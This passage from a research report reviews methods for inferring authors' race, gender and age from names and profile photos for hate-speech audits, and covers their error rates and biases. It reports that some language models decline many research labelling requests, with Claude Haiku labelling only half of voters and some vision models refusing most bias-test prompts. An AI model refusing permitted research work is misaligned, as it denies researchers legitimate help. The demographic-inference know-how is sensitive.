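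First names can help predict race, because distinctively Black first names became more popular after the 1960s. But Kozlowski and colleagues advised against using them because the table available at the time, from Tzioumis (2018), *Demographic aspects of first names*, came from mortgage applicants, of whom 82.6% were white and only 4.2% Black. That objection is weaker now that the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) has announced tables of first names by race based on the census itself.

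### Eight tools against 19,924 scholars

Lockhart and colleagues ran the most detailed check of name tools. They emailed a survey to all 139,882 addresses listed on recent articles in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 people took it. They then ran the respondents' published names through four gender tools and four race tools. The error rates exclude anyone for whom a tool returned no label.

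The most popular gender tool, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of people overall. Some groups fared much worse.

| Group | Wrong gender label |
|---|---|
| Non-binary people | 100% |
| Transgender people | 57% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Women who had changed their first name | 9% |
| Men who had changed their first name | 1% |

The tool mislabelled women 3.5 times as often as men. Given the overall error rate, this implies that it mislabelled roughly 2% of men and 6% to 7% of women. The figure for transgender people needs some care, because 92% of those mislabelled were also non-binary, and the tool could not have labelled them correctly. It mislabelled only 8% of transgender men.

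The high error rate for Chinese women comes largely from the way English-language databases write their names. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of two Mandarin names, one masculine and one feminine, that both become "Zhang Wei" in Latin letters. No tool can tell them apart without the original characters. Large gaps between groups remained when the researchers kept only labels with at least 99% confidence.

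Race was harder to predict. The best tool, predictrace, was wrong for 14% of people, and the worst of the four was wrong for 53%. The researchers scored generously, counting a label as correct if it matched any of the races a person had chosen. Predictrace was wrong for less than 10% of white, Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean scholars, but for 55% to 80% of those who were Black, Filipino, Middle Eastern or North African, or who described themselves as "other".

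Error rates also varied within groups. The tool correctly classified Black scholars more often if a parent had a PhD than if their parents hadn't gone to college, while the reverse was true for Indian scholars. An auditor who corrects for errors by assuming that all Black authors are equally likely to be mislabelled could therefore still get a biased result. Marriage may also contribute to errors, since 15% of the women whose race the tool got wrong had published under another surname, compared with 7% of the men.

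These rates don't apply directly to social media. Academics publish under their real names, so the rates are probably higher on Twitter, but how much higher depends on who is in the data.

Lockhart and colleagues recommend five principles:

1. Refuse to infer demographics from names when there is no good theoretical or ethical case for it.
2. Use names to study how other people perceive someone, not how that person identifies.
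3. Build the tool for the population under study, with the help of people who know its naming customs.
4. Study only groups that the tool identifies accurately.
5. Use names only for aggregate estimates, and check those estimates on the target population.

A hate speech audit has trouble meeting the second and fourth principles. The second is a problem because a classifier that reads only the post can't react to how people perceive the author's name. The fourth would rule out most comparisons of Black and white authors, because Lockhart and colleagues consider names a poor way to tell those two groups apart.

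### Stricter cutoffs undercount some groups

Researchers often try to avoid errors by keeping only names for which the probability of one race is above a threshold. A 90% threshold keeps Washington and Rodriguez but excludes Lee. Kozlowski and colleagues tested this on 1.6 million American first authors of scientific papers and found that, at 90%, every method they tried severely undercounted Black authors, because so few Black Americans have a name that meets the threshold.

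They also checked 300 authors' labels against photos and websites. "Asian" labels were mostly accurate at every threshold they tried from 70% up, but many "Black" labels between 70% and 80% were wrong or uncertain. The same cutoff is therefore less reliable for some groups than others. The researchers recommend keeping the probabilities instead of applying a cutoff. However, they measured the undercount against the sum of those same probabilities, so their comparison shows that thresholds distort the totals but not that the original totals were right.

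Names missing from the table cause a related problem. The national racial mix can be a poor guess for people with these names, since the scientists in this dataset were 24.5% Asian, compared with 5.0% of the population. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest using the average of the auditor's own dataset instead, but that would still undercount groups with many recent immigrants, whose surnames are less likely to be in the census table.

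Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, compared self-reported race with the labels in a commercial voter database, which assigns each person their most likely race. In North Carolina, the share it labelled Black was 28.2% smaller than the share of voters who said they were Black. Inaccurate probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of that shortfall, and picking the most likely race accounted for the other 11.9.

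The second problem would remain even with perfect probabilities. If 100 voters each have a 40% chance of being Black and a 60% chance of being white, about 40 of them are Black, but the rule labels none of them Black. Requiring 80% confidence made the undercount in the database worse.

Dong and colleagues propose choosing all the labels together, so that the totals match the probabilities. In the example, 40 of the 100 voters would get the label "Black". Since nothing distinguishes one voter from another, 52 labels would be right on average, compared with 60 if every voter got the label "white". On the real voter data, where probabilities differ from person to person, the method reduced accuracy very little.

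### Language models as name classifiers

Large language models are trained on text about many people, so they can connect names with groups without a lookup table. Dasanaike tested six of them on voters from Florida and North Carolina, with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people. Given full name and county, Google's Gemini 3 Flash correctly classified 83.8% of the Florida voters, compared with 68.2% for BISG. Among Black voters in Florida, it correctly classified 81.7%, compared with 48.8% for BISG.

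The comparison favours the language model, because BISG used only the surname and county. With the same information, Gemini was right for 76.0%, so about half of its lead came from first names. Smaller models did worse. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini identified 48.9% of Florida's Black voters even with their full names, no better than BISG.

The models' accuracy doesn't seem to come mainly from memorising the voter files, which include each voter's race. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that accuracy holds up for people who registered after the models' training data ended, and for invented names that appear in no voter file.

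In tests by Pipal and colleagues, language models look less impressive next to pyethnicity, a spelling model that uses full names and was trained on voter files. Pyethnicity labelled all the North Carolina voters and was right for 78.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly labelled 71.2% of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 was highly accurate on the half of voters it labelled, but pyethnicity was slightly more accurate on the same people, so Haiku's high accuracy reflected which voters it labelled. When the language models labelled a voter whom pyethnicity had got wrong, they were right only 11% to 21% of the time.

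Voters, though, are similar to the people pyethnicity was trained on. Among authors cited in political science journals, who come from many countries, Gemini agreed with a human coder's judgment of race for 88.7% of those it labelled and pyethnicity for 71.0%. A newer model might also beat pyethnicity on American voters. In Dasanaike's study, Gemini 3 Flash scored 82.3% in North Carolina from full names alone, but the two studies used different samples.

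When Pipal and colleagues added the voter's county to the request, the share of voters Haiku labelled fell to 31.1%. They suggest that the county made the request look more like a question about an identifiable person.

Language models also can't supply information that a name lacks. The same study tested 10,000 Chinese first names in Latin letters, chosen to include many ambiguous ones. Guessing the majority gender for every name would be right for only 79.7% of the people with those names. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 28.4% of the names and picked the majority gender for 87.7% of those. Genderize.io labelled 79.3% and picked the majority gender for 70.4% of those.

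Combining methods may work better than choosing between them. Pipal and colleagues used a language model's answer, or its refusal, as extra evidence to update the BISG probabilities, which raised accuracy from 74.1% to between 77.9% and 79.4%. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) uses language models to write lists of surnames typical of each group, then combines those lists with location. The approach can therefore be used in countries that don't publish surnames by race. In the paper's tests, the resulting probabilities were accurate and gave estimates of racial disparities comparable to those from existing methods.

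### Can a name stand in for a person's group?

A more basic objection is that names don't measure how people identify. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) argues that only people themselves can confirm this, so nobody can know how often a name tool is wrong without asking them. An error rate measured in one population also may not hold in another. The 4.6% error rate among social scientists, for example, is a poor guide to the rate among Twitter users in India.

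When a name is ambiguous, an auditor has to choose between two kinds of error. If a tool labels everyone named Miaoran female because 60% of them are, its errors on that name will all be in the same direction. If the auditor drops everyone with that name, the sample changes and the results may change too.

The last step concerns construct validity, or whether an indicator measures what it is supposed to measure. Parents choose most names, so a name may reveal more about the parents than about the child. Names are imprecise even as a guide to how others perceive a person's race. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, asked people about 600 names and found none that everyone associated with the same race. Lakisha Jackson was the name most often seen as Black, by 89.1% of respondents.

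Gautam and colleagues accept research on names themselves and on how people perceive names, but they reject using names to infer the identities of real people, even to promote fairness. *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025) studies names themselves. It compares citation counts across first names according to how strongly each name is associated with one gender, without assigning a gender to any author. An auditor could similarly test whether a classifier wrongly flags more posts under names that are mostly women's. This would avoid labelling anyone, but it would answer a narrower question than whether the classifier treats women unfairly.

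In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) accept much of the ethical criticism of gender prediction. They argue that it is illegitimate because it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, but that it can still give a valid estimate of a disparity between men and women as groups. It can't validly estimate discrimination against transgender and non-binary people, whom the method mislabels or leaves out. They would allow it only when it helps to fight discrimination and no other reasonable method would do.

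This reply is persuasive for gender, where the labels are right for most men and women who use their real names. It is much weaker for race inferred from surnames alone, because on Twitter those labels barely separated Black users from everyone else. An auditor can also meet part of Gautam and colleagues' first objection by surveying a sample of the authors in the audit to estimate how many labels are wrong. But if women with ambiguous names write differently from women named Mary, the classifier may wrongly flag their posts at a different rate, so the auditor would also need to compare how often it wrongly flags posts by correctly and incorrectly labelled authors.

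## How many authors can be labelled from a profile photo, and how accurately?

Software can detect a single face in only about three in ten Twitter profile photos, and some of those faces are not the author's. On clear photos, most commercial services have matched people's judgment of gender more than 90% of the time, but they have done worse on race and much worse on age. Several companies have since withdrawn the features that earlier studies relied on, so researchers now also use open models.

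### From an account to a label

An auditor first collects each author's profile photo and sends it to a face analysis service. The service returns a rectangle around each face it finds, with a list of attributes. In the 2010s, Face++, which Huang and colleagues used, returned a gender, an estimated age and one of three races (white, Black or Asian).

The service can't identify the account's owner, so if a photo contains several faces, the auditor has to choose one, as Huang and colleagues did, or drop the photo. Dropping such photos avoids some wrong labels but reduces coverage.

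Some researchers also discard labels with low confidence scores. An and Kwak (2019), in *Gender and Racial Diversity in Commercial Brands' Advertising Images on Social Media*, ignored any Face++ result with a score below 0.7. This helps only if wrong labels tend to have lower scores. Chakraborty, Messias and colleagues (2017), in *Who Makes Trends?*, found that Face++'s confidence scores on Twitter photos averaged 95% for gender and 86% for race. When three volunteers labelled 100 of those photos, Face++ matched the majority on 88% for gender and 79% for race. Its confidence scores therefore seem to have been too high, although with 100 photos the margins of error are about 6 and 8 points.

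A confidence cut-off can also change the racial mix of a sample. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled almost 200 million pictures of people in a dataset used to train image models. Keeping only the more confident race labels raised the share of people labelled white, so they kept all the labels.

### Following 10,000 authors

In *Inferring Social Media Users' Demographics from Profile Pictures*, Jung, An and colleagues (2017) measured how many authors are left after each step. They collected the photos of 10,309 Twitter users who had retweeted or replied to a large media company, sent them to Face++ and checked many of the results by hand. The right-hand column of the table scales their counts to 10,000 authors.

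| Stage | Photos in the study | Per 10,000 authors |
|---|---|---|
| Photo submitted | 10,309 | 10,000 |
| At least one face detected | 3,566 | 3,459 |
| Exactly one face detected | 3,177 | 3,082 |
| Photo could plausibly show the author | 2,039 of 2,402 checked | 2,616 |

The last row assumes that the unchecked photos were like the checked ones. Of the 363 photos that failed the check, 180 showed several people although Face++ had found only one face, 121 showed characters such as Superman, and 62 were mostly memes and celebrities. An auditor who trusted Face++ whenever it found one face would therefore label about 466 of the 10,000 authors from a photo that shows someone else or doesn't make clear which person is the author. The true number may be higher, because a photo showing only the author's sister would have passed the check.

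The researchers couldn't check the other 775 single-face photos because the users had already changed them. Changed photos are a problem for audits of old datasets, where the current photo may be years newer than the posts. A new photo of the same person should rarely change the race or gender label, but it can easily change the age label.

Face++ also missed many people. Jung and colleagues checked 2,488 of the photos in which Face++ had found no face and judged that 688 probably showed the user. In 250 of these, only half the face was visible. Other users wore glasses or sunglasses, had their backs to the camera or appeared very small. Only 59 photos showed a complete, recognisable face that Face++ had missed for no obvious reason.

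At that rate, Face++ would miss about 1,800 of the 10,000 authors. A perfect detector would raise the total from about 2,600 to 4,400, not counting group photos. Most of the remaining authors don't show themselves. Like people who hide their names, they may post differently from other users.

Coverage varies between samples. In the English data that Huang and colleagues labelled, at least 39% of the training tweets had photo-based labels, but the share of authors with such labels may have been lower.

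### Four services, three sets of photos

*Assessing the Accuracy of Four Popular Face Recognition Tools* (2018), by the same researchers, compared Face++ with services from IBM, Amazon and Microsoft. They left out Google's service because it didn't infer gender.

They used three sets of photos. The first contained clear portraits of 100 celebrities, balanced by race and age group and nearly balanced by gender. The second, IMDb-Wiki, had about 52,000 photos of people whose gender and birth date were known, but many of the photos were grey, badly cropped or crowded. The third had 1,000 photos drawn at random from their earlier Twitter collection, and they asked three crowd workers to judge each person's gender and age.

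The table shows the share of photos in which each service found a face and its accuracy on those faces. Age accuracy is the share of people the service placed in the correct one of seven age bands, such as 25–34.

| Test | Face++ | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face found, celebrities | 100% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Face found, IMDb-Wiki | 62.4% | 79.7% | 76.8% | 71.2% |
| Face found, Twitter (gender set) | 100% | 93.6% | 91.7% | 90.1% |
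| Gender, celebrities | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gender, IMDb-Wiki | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Gender, Twitter | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Age band, celebrities | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Age band, IMDb-Wiki | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Age band, Twitter | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Race, celebrities | 0.93 | – | – | – |

IBM's gender scores are probably a little too low. For some faces its service returned "woman" with a confidence of zero, and the researchers counted all of those answers as wrong, even when the person was a woman.

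The Twitter scores, by contrast, probably overstate accuracy on ordinary profile photos, because the researchers kept only photos on which all three workers agreed: 592 of the 1,000 photos for gender and 165 for age. This left out the faces that people find ambiguous, which software is also likely to get wrong. The reference labels are also the workers' perceptions, since nobody asked the users for their gender or age.

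Face++ estimated an age range for each celebrity, and on average even the top of that range was 1.6 years below the person's real age. Jung and colleagues suggest that cosmetic surgery, make-up and hair dye may make ages hard to judge. Such errors matter less in an audit that only splits authors into "younger" and "older", as Huang and colleagues did, because the label changes only if the error moves someone across the dividing line.

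### Was Face++ the most accurate on Twitter?

In this comparison's published scores for Twitter photos, Face++ came third of four services for gender and a distant second for age. Its gender score trailed the top two by more than sampling error can explain, since each service labelled more than 330 photos. The scores therefore don't support Huang and colleagues, who wrote that they chose Face++ partly because this comparison had found it the most accurate service on Twitter photos.

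Face++ did come first at finding faces, with a perfect detection score. If a missed face counts as an error, its gender accuracy stays at 93%, while Amazon's drops to 90%, Microsoft's to 89% and IBM's to 73%. This is the strongest evidence for the claim, but the perfect score is suspicious because Face++ had missed many people in the same Twitter collection a year earlier and found the fewest faces in IMDb-Wiki.

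The researchers also used only 373 of the 592 photos with an agreed gender and 94 of the 165 with an agreed age, without explaining why. They may have kept only photos in which Face++ found a face, which would have guaranteed its 100% score.

An and Kwak described Face++ much as Huang and colleagues did, writing in 2019 that a recent study had found it as good as or better than other commercial tools across several datasets. They were apparently referring to the comparison they had both worked on, in which Amazon and Microsoft did better than Face++ on gender in both of the larger datasets.

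Face++ was the only one of the four that returned race, which was a stronger reason to choose it. But the comparison tested race only on the celebrity portraits, and Jung and colleagues warned that the 93% accuracy might reflect the quality of those photos. The 79% that Chakraborty and colleagues measured on ordinary Twitter photos is a better guide for an audit, even though they tested only 100 photos. *Methods to Establish Race or Ethnicity of Twitter Users*, a scoping review of studies that inferred race from photos, names or text, found accuracies from 45% to 93%, with significantly lower accuracy for non-white groups.

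Photos of the wrong person reduce accuracy further. If 85% of single-face photos show the author, and Face++ assigns the same race as observers would in 79% of those, about 67% of the labels will be correct and based on the author's own face. A few more will be correct by chance, for example when a white user's photo shows a white celebrity.

### A high agreement score for age

Kostakos, Pandya and colleagues (2018) reported a more favourable result for age in *Inferring demographic data of marginalized users in Twitter with computer vision APIs*. They argued that existing methods often neglect marginalised users and text in languages other than English. Reading a photo doesn't depend on the user's language, so they labelled Twitter users with Microsoft's face service and compared its age groups with labels people assigned by hand. Agreement was 0.89 in a sample of 1,163 users and 0.90 in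 a sample of 659, which they called "very good".

These figures are not accuracies. They are values of Gwet's AC1, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

AC1 = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the share of users on whom the two sets of labels agree, and e is the agreement expected by chance. With two age groups, e is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of users in the younger group, averaged over the two sets of labels.

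AC1 can be high even if a tool never correctly labels anyone in the smaller group. Suppose people label 90% of users "younger" and a program labels everyone "younger". Agreement, p, is then 0.90. The average q is 0.95, so e is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89. Cohen's kappa, a more common measure of agreement beyond chance, would be zero. Microsoft's service may have done much better than this program, but an AC1 of 0.89 isn't enough to show that it did. An auditor would need to know how often the service was right in each age group.

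### What the services return in 2026

Two of the four services that Jung and colleagues tested no longer offer general access to gender or age labelling, and none of the four now advertises race labelling.

| Service | Returned in 2018 | Returned in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Gender, age, race | Gender, age |
| IBM | Gender, age | Service closed |
| Amazon | Gender, age | Gender, age |
| Microsoft | Gender, age | Age, by request only |

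IBM was the first to stop offering face analysis software. In a letter to members of Congress, reported in Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020), chief executive Arvind Krishna wrote that IBM no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. He also opposed using such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. IBM stopped accepting new users of its wider image recognition service in January 2021 and shut it down that December.

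Microsoft stopped offering gender, age and emotion labels to new customers on June 21, 2022, and gave existing customers until June 30, 2023 to stop using them. It said people could misuse the labels in ways that expose others to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. Microsoft's current documentation, *What is the Azure Face service?*, lists gender and emotion as retired and age as "limited", which means a customer has to email Microsoft with a responsible use. The face service itself is open only to customers and partners that Microsoft manages directly, so an independent auditor may not get access to it.

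Amazon's face analysis still returns a gender label and an age range, according to AWS's *FaceDetail*. AWS cautions that the gender labels describe how a face looks in one image and that customers shouldn't use them to determine anyone's gender identity. It considers them best suited to overall statistics, and a copy of its documentation on MetaCPAN, a site for Perl programmers, gives the example of the percentage of women on a social media platform. A bias audit also reports only overall statistics, but it compares error rates between groups. This is more demanding than counting women, because wrong labels that cancel out in a count can still distort the comparison.

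The Face++ product page *Face Attributes* lists age, gender and "beauty", but not race, and gives no reason for the change. Repeating the audit by Huang and colleagues with the current attributes would therefore produce no race labels. Face++ now allows 500 free detection requests a month, so without a paid account, processing one photo for each of the 64,067 English authors would take more than ten years. At the 2018 price, processing those photos would have cost about $6.

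*FairFace* (2019) noted that most commercial providers had already stopped offering race labels. Kairos' *Karios retires diversity recognition app* reports that more than 10 million people had uploaded selfies to the company's app, which guessed their ethnicity. Kairos withdrew the app after people raised concerns about privacy and safety, and acknowledged that its five categories didn't represent the real diversity of culture and race.

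Among other providers, Tencent Cloud's *DetectFace* lists gender and age but not race, and Hive's *Demographic Attributes* offers age and "perceived" gender. Google's *Face Detection* returns no demographic information. Unlike these services, SkyBiometry includes ethnicity, and its documentation lists five categories: white, Black, Asian, Indian and Hispanic.

### Open classifiers and vision-language models

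Researchers can instead train a classifier on a public collection of labelled faces, such as *FairFace*, which was designed to balance race, gender and age. If they run the classifier on their own computer, it doesn't change unless they change it, so other people can repeat the audit. They also don't have to send anyone's photo to a company.

Girrbach and colleagues used three vision-language models, which are language models that can also process images, to label millions of pictures of people. They then trained their classifiers mostly on pictures to which all three models gave the same label. The classifiers were right 97.2% of the time for gender and 87.4% for race or ethnicity. Both figures overstate the classifiers' accuracy, because the three models also supplied the correct answers and the test mostly left out pictures on which they disagreed. On two other datasets, the gender classifier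 scored 95% and 90%.

The researchers also had two people label 648 pictures. The race classifier agreed with them about as much as they agreed with each other. Its average Cohen's kappa with them was 0.638, and theirs with each other was 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement. A better classifier could hardly agree with people more, because perceived race is partly a matter of opinion. People disagreed most about who was white, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian.

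An auditor can also ask a vision-language model to label a profile photo. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several such models and CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, on 1,000 AI-generated pictures that ten trained annotators had labelled.

| Model | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 97.4% | 77.1% | 69.6% |
| MiniCPM-V-2 | 98.2% | 88.5% | 32.4% |
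| MiniCPM-V-2.5 | 100% | 78.9% | 61.5% |
| InternVL | 100% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
| InternVL, trained further on FairFace | 100% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

Further training on labelled faces raised InternVL's accuracy on race by 24 points. Newer versions of a model can be less accurate on some attributes. MiniCPM-V-2.5 was much better than its predecessor on age but almost 10 points worse on race.

Accuracy would probably be lower on real profile photos. The test used only three broad age bands and four races. Luo and colleagues left out Hispanic people because they thought it impossible to identify them reliably by sight without stereotyping, but an American audit can't easily leave out such a large group. GPT-4o identified race correctly for only 85% of real Twitter users, even when it had their names, descriptions and tweets as well as their photos.

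Vision-language models may also refuse to answer. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 prompts from each of four existing bias tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 49% to 97% of them, depending on the test, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100%. Both are older models. Three open models refused between 35% and 94%, so switching to an open model doesn't guarantee an answer.

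Most questions in these tests are about things a photo can't show, such as a person's job or intelligence. Models may refuse direct questions about gender, age or race at a quite different rate, and GPT-4o did label the Twitter users' photos. An auditor should therefore try the exact request on a sample of photos and count refusals separately for each group. A purpose-built classifier avoids refusals because it always returns one of a fixed set of labels. The set that Girrbach and colleagues used includes "unclear", which their classifier chose more often than people did.

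## Whose faces do commercial services get wrong, and has that changed?

In 2017, three commercial services mislabelled the gender of at least a fifth of darker-skinned women and fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. All three had improved by August 2018, two of them greatly. Two of the companies have since stopped offering gender labels, and most newer tests cover open models rather than the services an auditor can still buy.

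### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested whether a good average hid poor results for some groups. The photo collections developers used for testing made such a problem easy to miss. In one US government collection, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, so mislabelling 34.5% of them would add just 1.5 percentage points to a service's overall error rate.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist placed each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, which divides skin into six types. The researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". They used skin type instead of race because people of one race can look very different and racial categories vary between countries. They labeled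 each person's gender from names, titles such as "Ms" and appearance, so the labels mostly recorded perceived gender.

In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through the services of Microsoft, Face++ and IBM. The table shows the share of each group that got the wrong gender label. The group sizes are approximate.

| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
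| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| All darker-skinned people | 589 | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| All lighter-skinned people | 681 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

(The 6.0% for Face++ is probably a misprint. An error rate of 4.7% for all lighter-skinned people would require a rate of nearly 10% for the women.)

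The paper defines its error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value", which would normally mean the share of "female" labels that are wrong. But the published numbers only add up if the error rate is the share of women whom the service labelled male, which is how most readers interpret the headline figures. The paper therefore seems to have swapped the names of two measures.

The other measure shows an auditor how far to trust a label. When Face++ labelled a darker-skinned person female, it was right 98.8% of the time. When it labelled one male, it was right only 76.6% of the time, so almost a quarter of the darker-skinned people it labelled male were women. An audit that used such labels to compare Black women with Black men would count a third of the women as men.

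Photo quality doesn't seem to explain the results. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose 437 members had good, consistent photos and a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Face++ mislabelled 36.0% of those women, 0.5% of the darker-skinned men and no lighter-skinned people. The comparison is rough because only about 27 of the South African members were lighter-skinned women.

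Skin colour may not be the direct cause either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that it may correlate with face shapes or gender presentations that were rare in the services' training data.

An auditor can't assume these rates apply to social media. Parliamentary portraits are easy to label because people face the camera in good light, so the researchers expected more errors on everyday photos. The darker-skinned members of parliament also came almost entirely from three African countries and may not resemble Black Twitter users in the United States. None of the six countries was in Asia or Latin America.

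### Was Face++ better on darker skin?

Huang and colleagues' audit used Face++ to label authors from their profile photos, partly because they understood it to be relatively good on darker skin. *Gender Shades* gives that claim little support. It reported error rates on all darker faces of 12.9% for Microsoft, 16.5% for Face++ and 22.4% for IBM.

Face++ did best only on darker-skinned men, and even that result is less impressive than it looks, because the service strongly favoured the label "male", which reduces errors on men. It mislabelled 21.3% of all women and 0.7% of all men.

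Face++ had the smallest gap in error rates between darker and lighter faces, at 11.8 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for Microsoft and 19.2 for IBM. But its gap was smaller than Microsoft's only because it made more mistakes on lighter faces. The test also covered only gender, so we can't tell from it whether Face++ labelled race correctly, which mattered most for Huang and colleagues' racial comparison.

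The audit's own accuracy check was too small to reveal high error rates for darker-skinned women. Face++ agreed with crowd workers on the gender of 94% of the 50 English-language authors checked. If five of those 50 had been darker-skinned women, an error rate of 34.5% would have produced fewer than two mistakes on average. But the audit appeared in 2020, after Face++ had released a much better version, so its gender labels may have been more accurate than the 2017 figures suggest.

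### The second test and the companies' replies

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and named them publicly two months later. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) examined whether this publicity had any effect. They repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Service | Darker-skinned women mislabelled, May 2017 | August 2018 |
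|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.37% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.50% |

Microsoft and Face++ had nearly closed the gap, and IBM had halved it. Their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so they didn't improve results for darker-skinned women by making them worse for everyone else. Amazon and Kairos performed about as badly as the original three had a year earlier, and neither mislabelled any lighter-skinned men. This suggests that the publicity helped, although nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos performed in 2017.

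The companies didn't have the test photos, but *Gender Shades* described the collection in enough detail for them to rebuild it from parliamentary websites. Some of the improvement could therefore apply only to similar portraits. Raji and Buolamwini recommend testing the services on other balanced collections.

IBM built its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured. The main difference was that IBM counted only labels with a confidence score above 0.99. In the original test, IBM's scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A strict cutoff therefore lowers the measured error partly by dropping darker-skinned women from the sample, much as strict cutoffs make name-based tools undercount Black authors.

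Amazon's result also shows that a high average accuracy can hide a high error rate for one group. In Jung and colleagues' comparison, Amazon's service matched people's judgment of gender on 98% of Twitter photos. That is compatible with a 31% error rate for darker-skinned women if the sample included few of them. The 98% also covers only photos on which all three workers agreed.

The companies responded differently. IBM and Microsoft mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, and presented more varied training data as much of the solution. Microsoft also mentioned diversity in hiring. Megvii, the company behind Face++, said little in public, at least in English. Kairos engaged with the findings even though the first study hadn't named it, and its founder wrote of a personal connection to the issue as a minority founder in the industry. Amazon was more defensive. Replying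 to a separate test by the American Civil Liberties Union, it argued that quality of life would suffer if society outlawed new technology because some people might abuse it.

### Transgender and non-binary people

*Gender Shades* put every member of parliament into one of two gender groups. Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness through Feedback*, object that gender depends on how people see themselves, so software can't read it from a face. The software can only detect physical features associated with sex and cues such as hairstyle and make-up, which don't reliably show a person's gender.

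The table shows how often each service returned the label that fitted the hashtag in a 2019 test on Instagram photos, with 350 photos for each hashtag. The people who posted the photos chose the hashtags, so the reference labels are closer to self-identified gender than in most tests of face analysis.

| Service | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 61.7% |
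| Clarifai | 95.1% | 98.3% | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| IBM | 98.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 71.4% |
| Microsoft | 100.0% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 72.8% |
| Average | 98.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 70.5% |

On average, the services labelled nearly three in ten trans men as female. They returned only two labels, male and female, so they couldn't correctly classify people who used the hashtags #nonbinary, #genderqueer or #agender.

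The test used only clear photos of a single face, so blurred or crowded pictures don't explain the errors. But people who post under #transman may look different from trans men who don't, and some of the people under #man may be trans, so the figures don't give the error rate for all trans people.

In a hate speech audit, such errors make the groups "male" and "female" less accurate and leave no group for trans or non-binary authors, so auditors can't tell whether a classifier wrongly flags these authors' posts. This omission is serious because some LGBTQ people use playful insults and reclaimed slurs, which classifiers can mistake for abuse.

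Quaresmini and Zanotti propose letting people correct the label, as they can when another person misgenders them. An auditor who labels authors without contacting them gives them no chance to do this. There is little sign of newer measurements, since Quaresmini and Zanotti's 2025 paper still relies on the 2019 figures.

### What image taggers say about men and women

Some auditors may want to use an image tagging service instead. A face analysis service fills in fixed fields such as gender and age, while a tagger returns a list of words describing what a picture seems to contain. Those words can include "woman" or "man", even if the company doesn't sell gender labelling as a feature.

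*Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms* (Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues, 2019) tested six image taggers on 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt. The portraits show 307 women and 290 men, of whom 197 are Black, 183 white, 109 Asian and 108 Latino. Because clothing and background are constant, differences in the tags should mostly reflect how the taggers respond to the people themselves.

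The researchers give the tags for three women, one Asian, one Black and one white. Imagga, a Bulgarian service, tagged all three "man" and "handsome", and two of them "beard". Microsoft's tagger gave all three "necktie" and tagged the white woman both "woman" and "man". None of the six taggers identified the Asian woman as a woman. Google's tagger listed only parts of the face, such as "chin" and "eyebrow". Three portraits are too few to estimate an error rate, but anyone looking at the photos would notice these mistakes.

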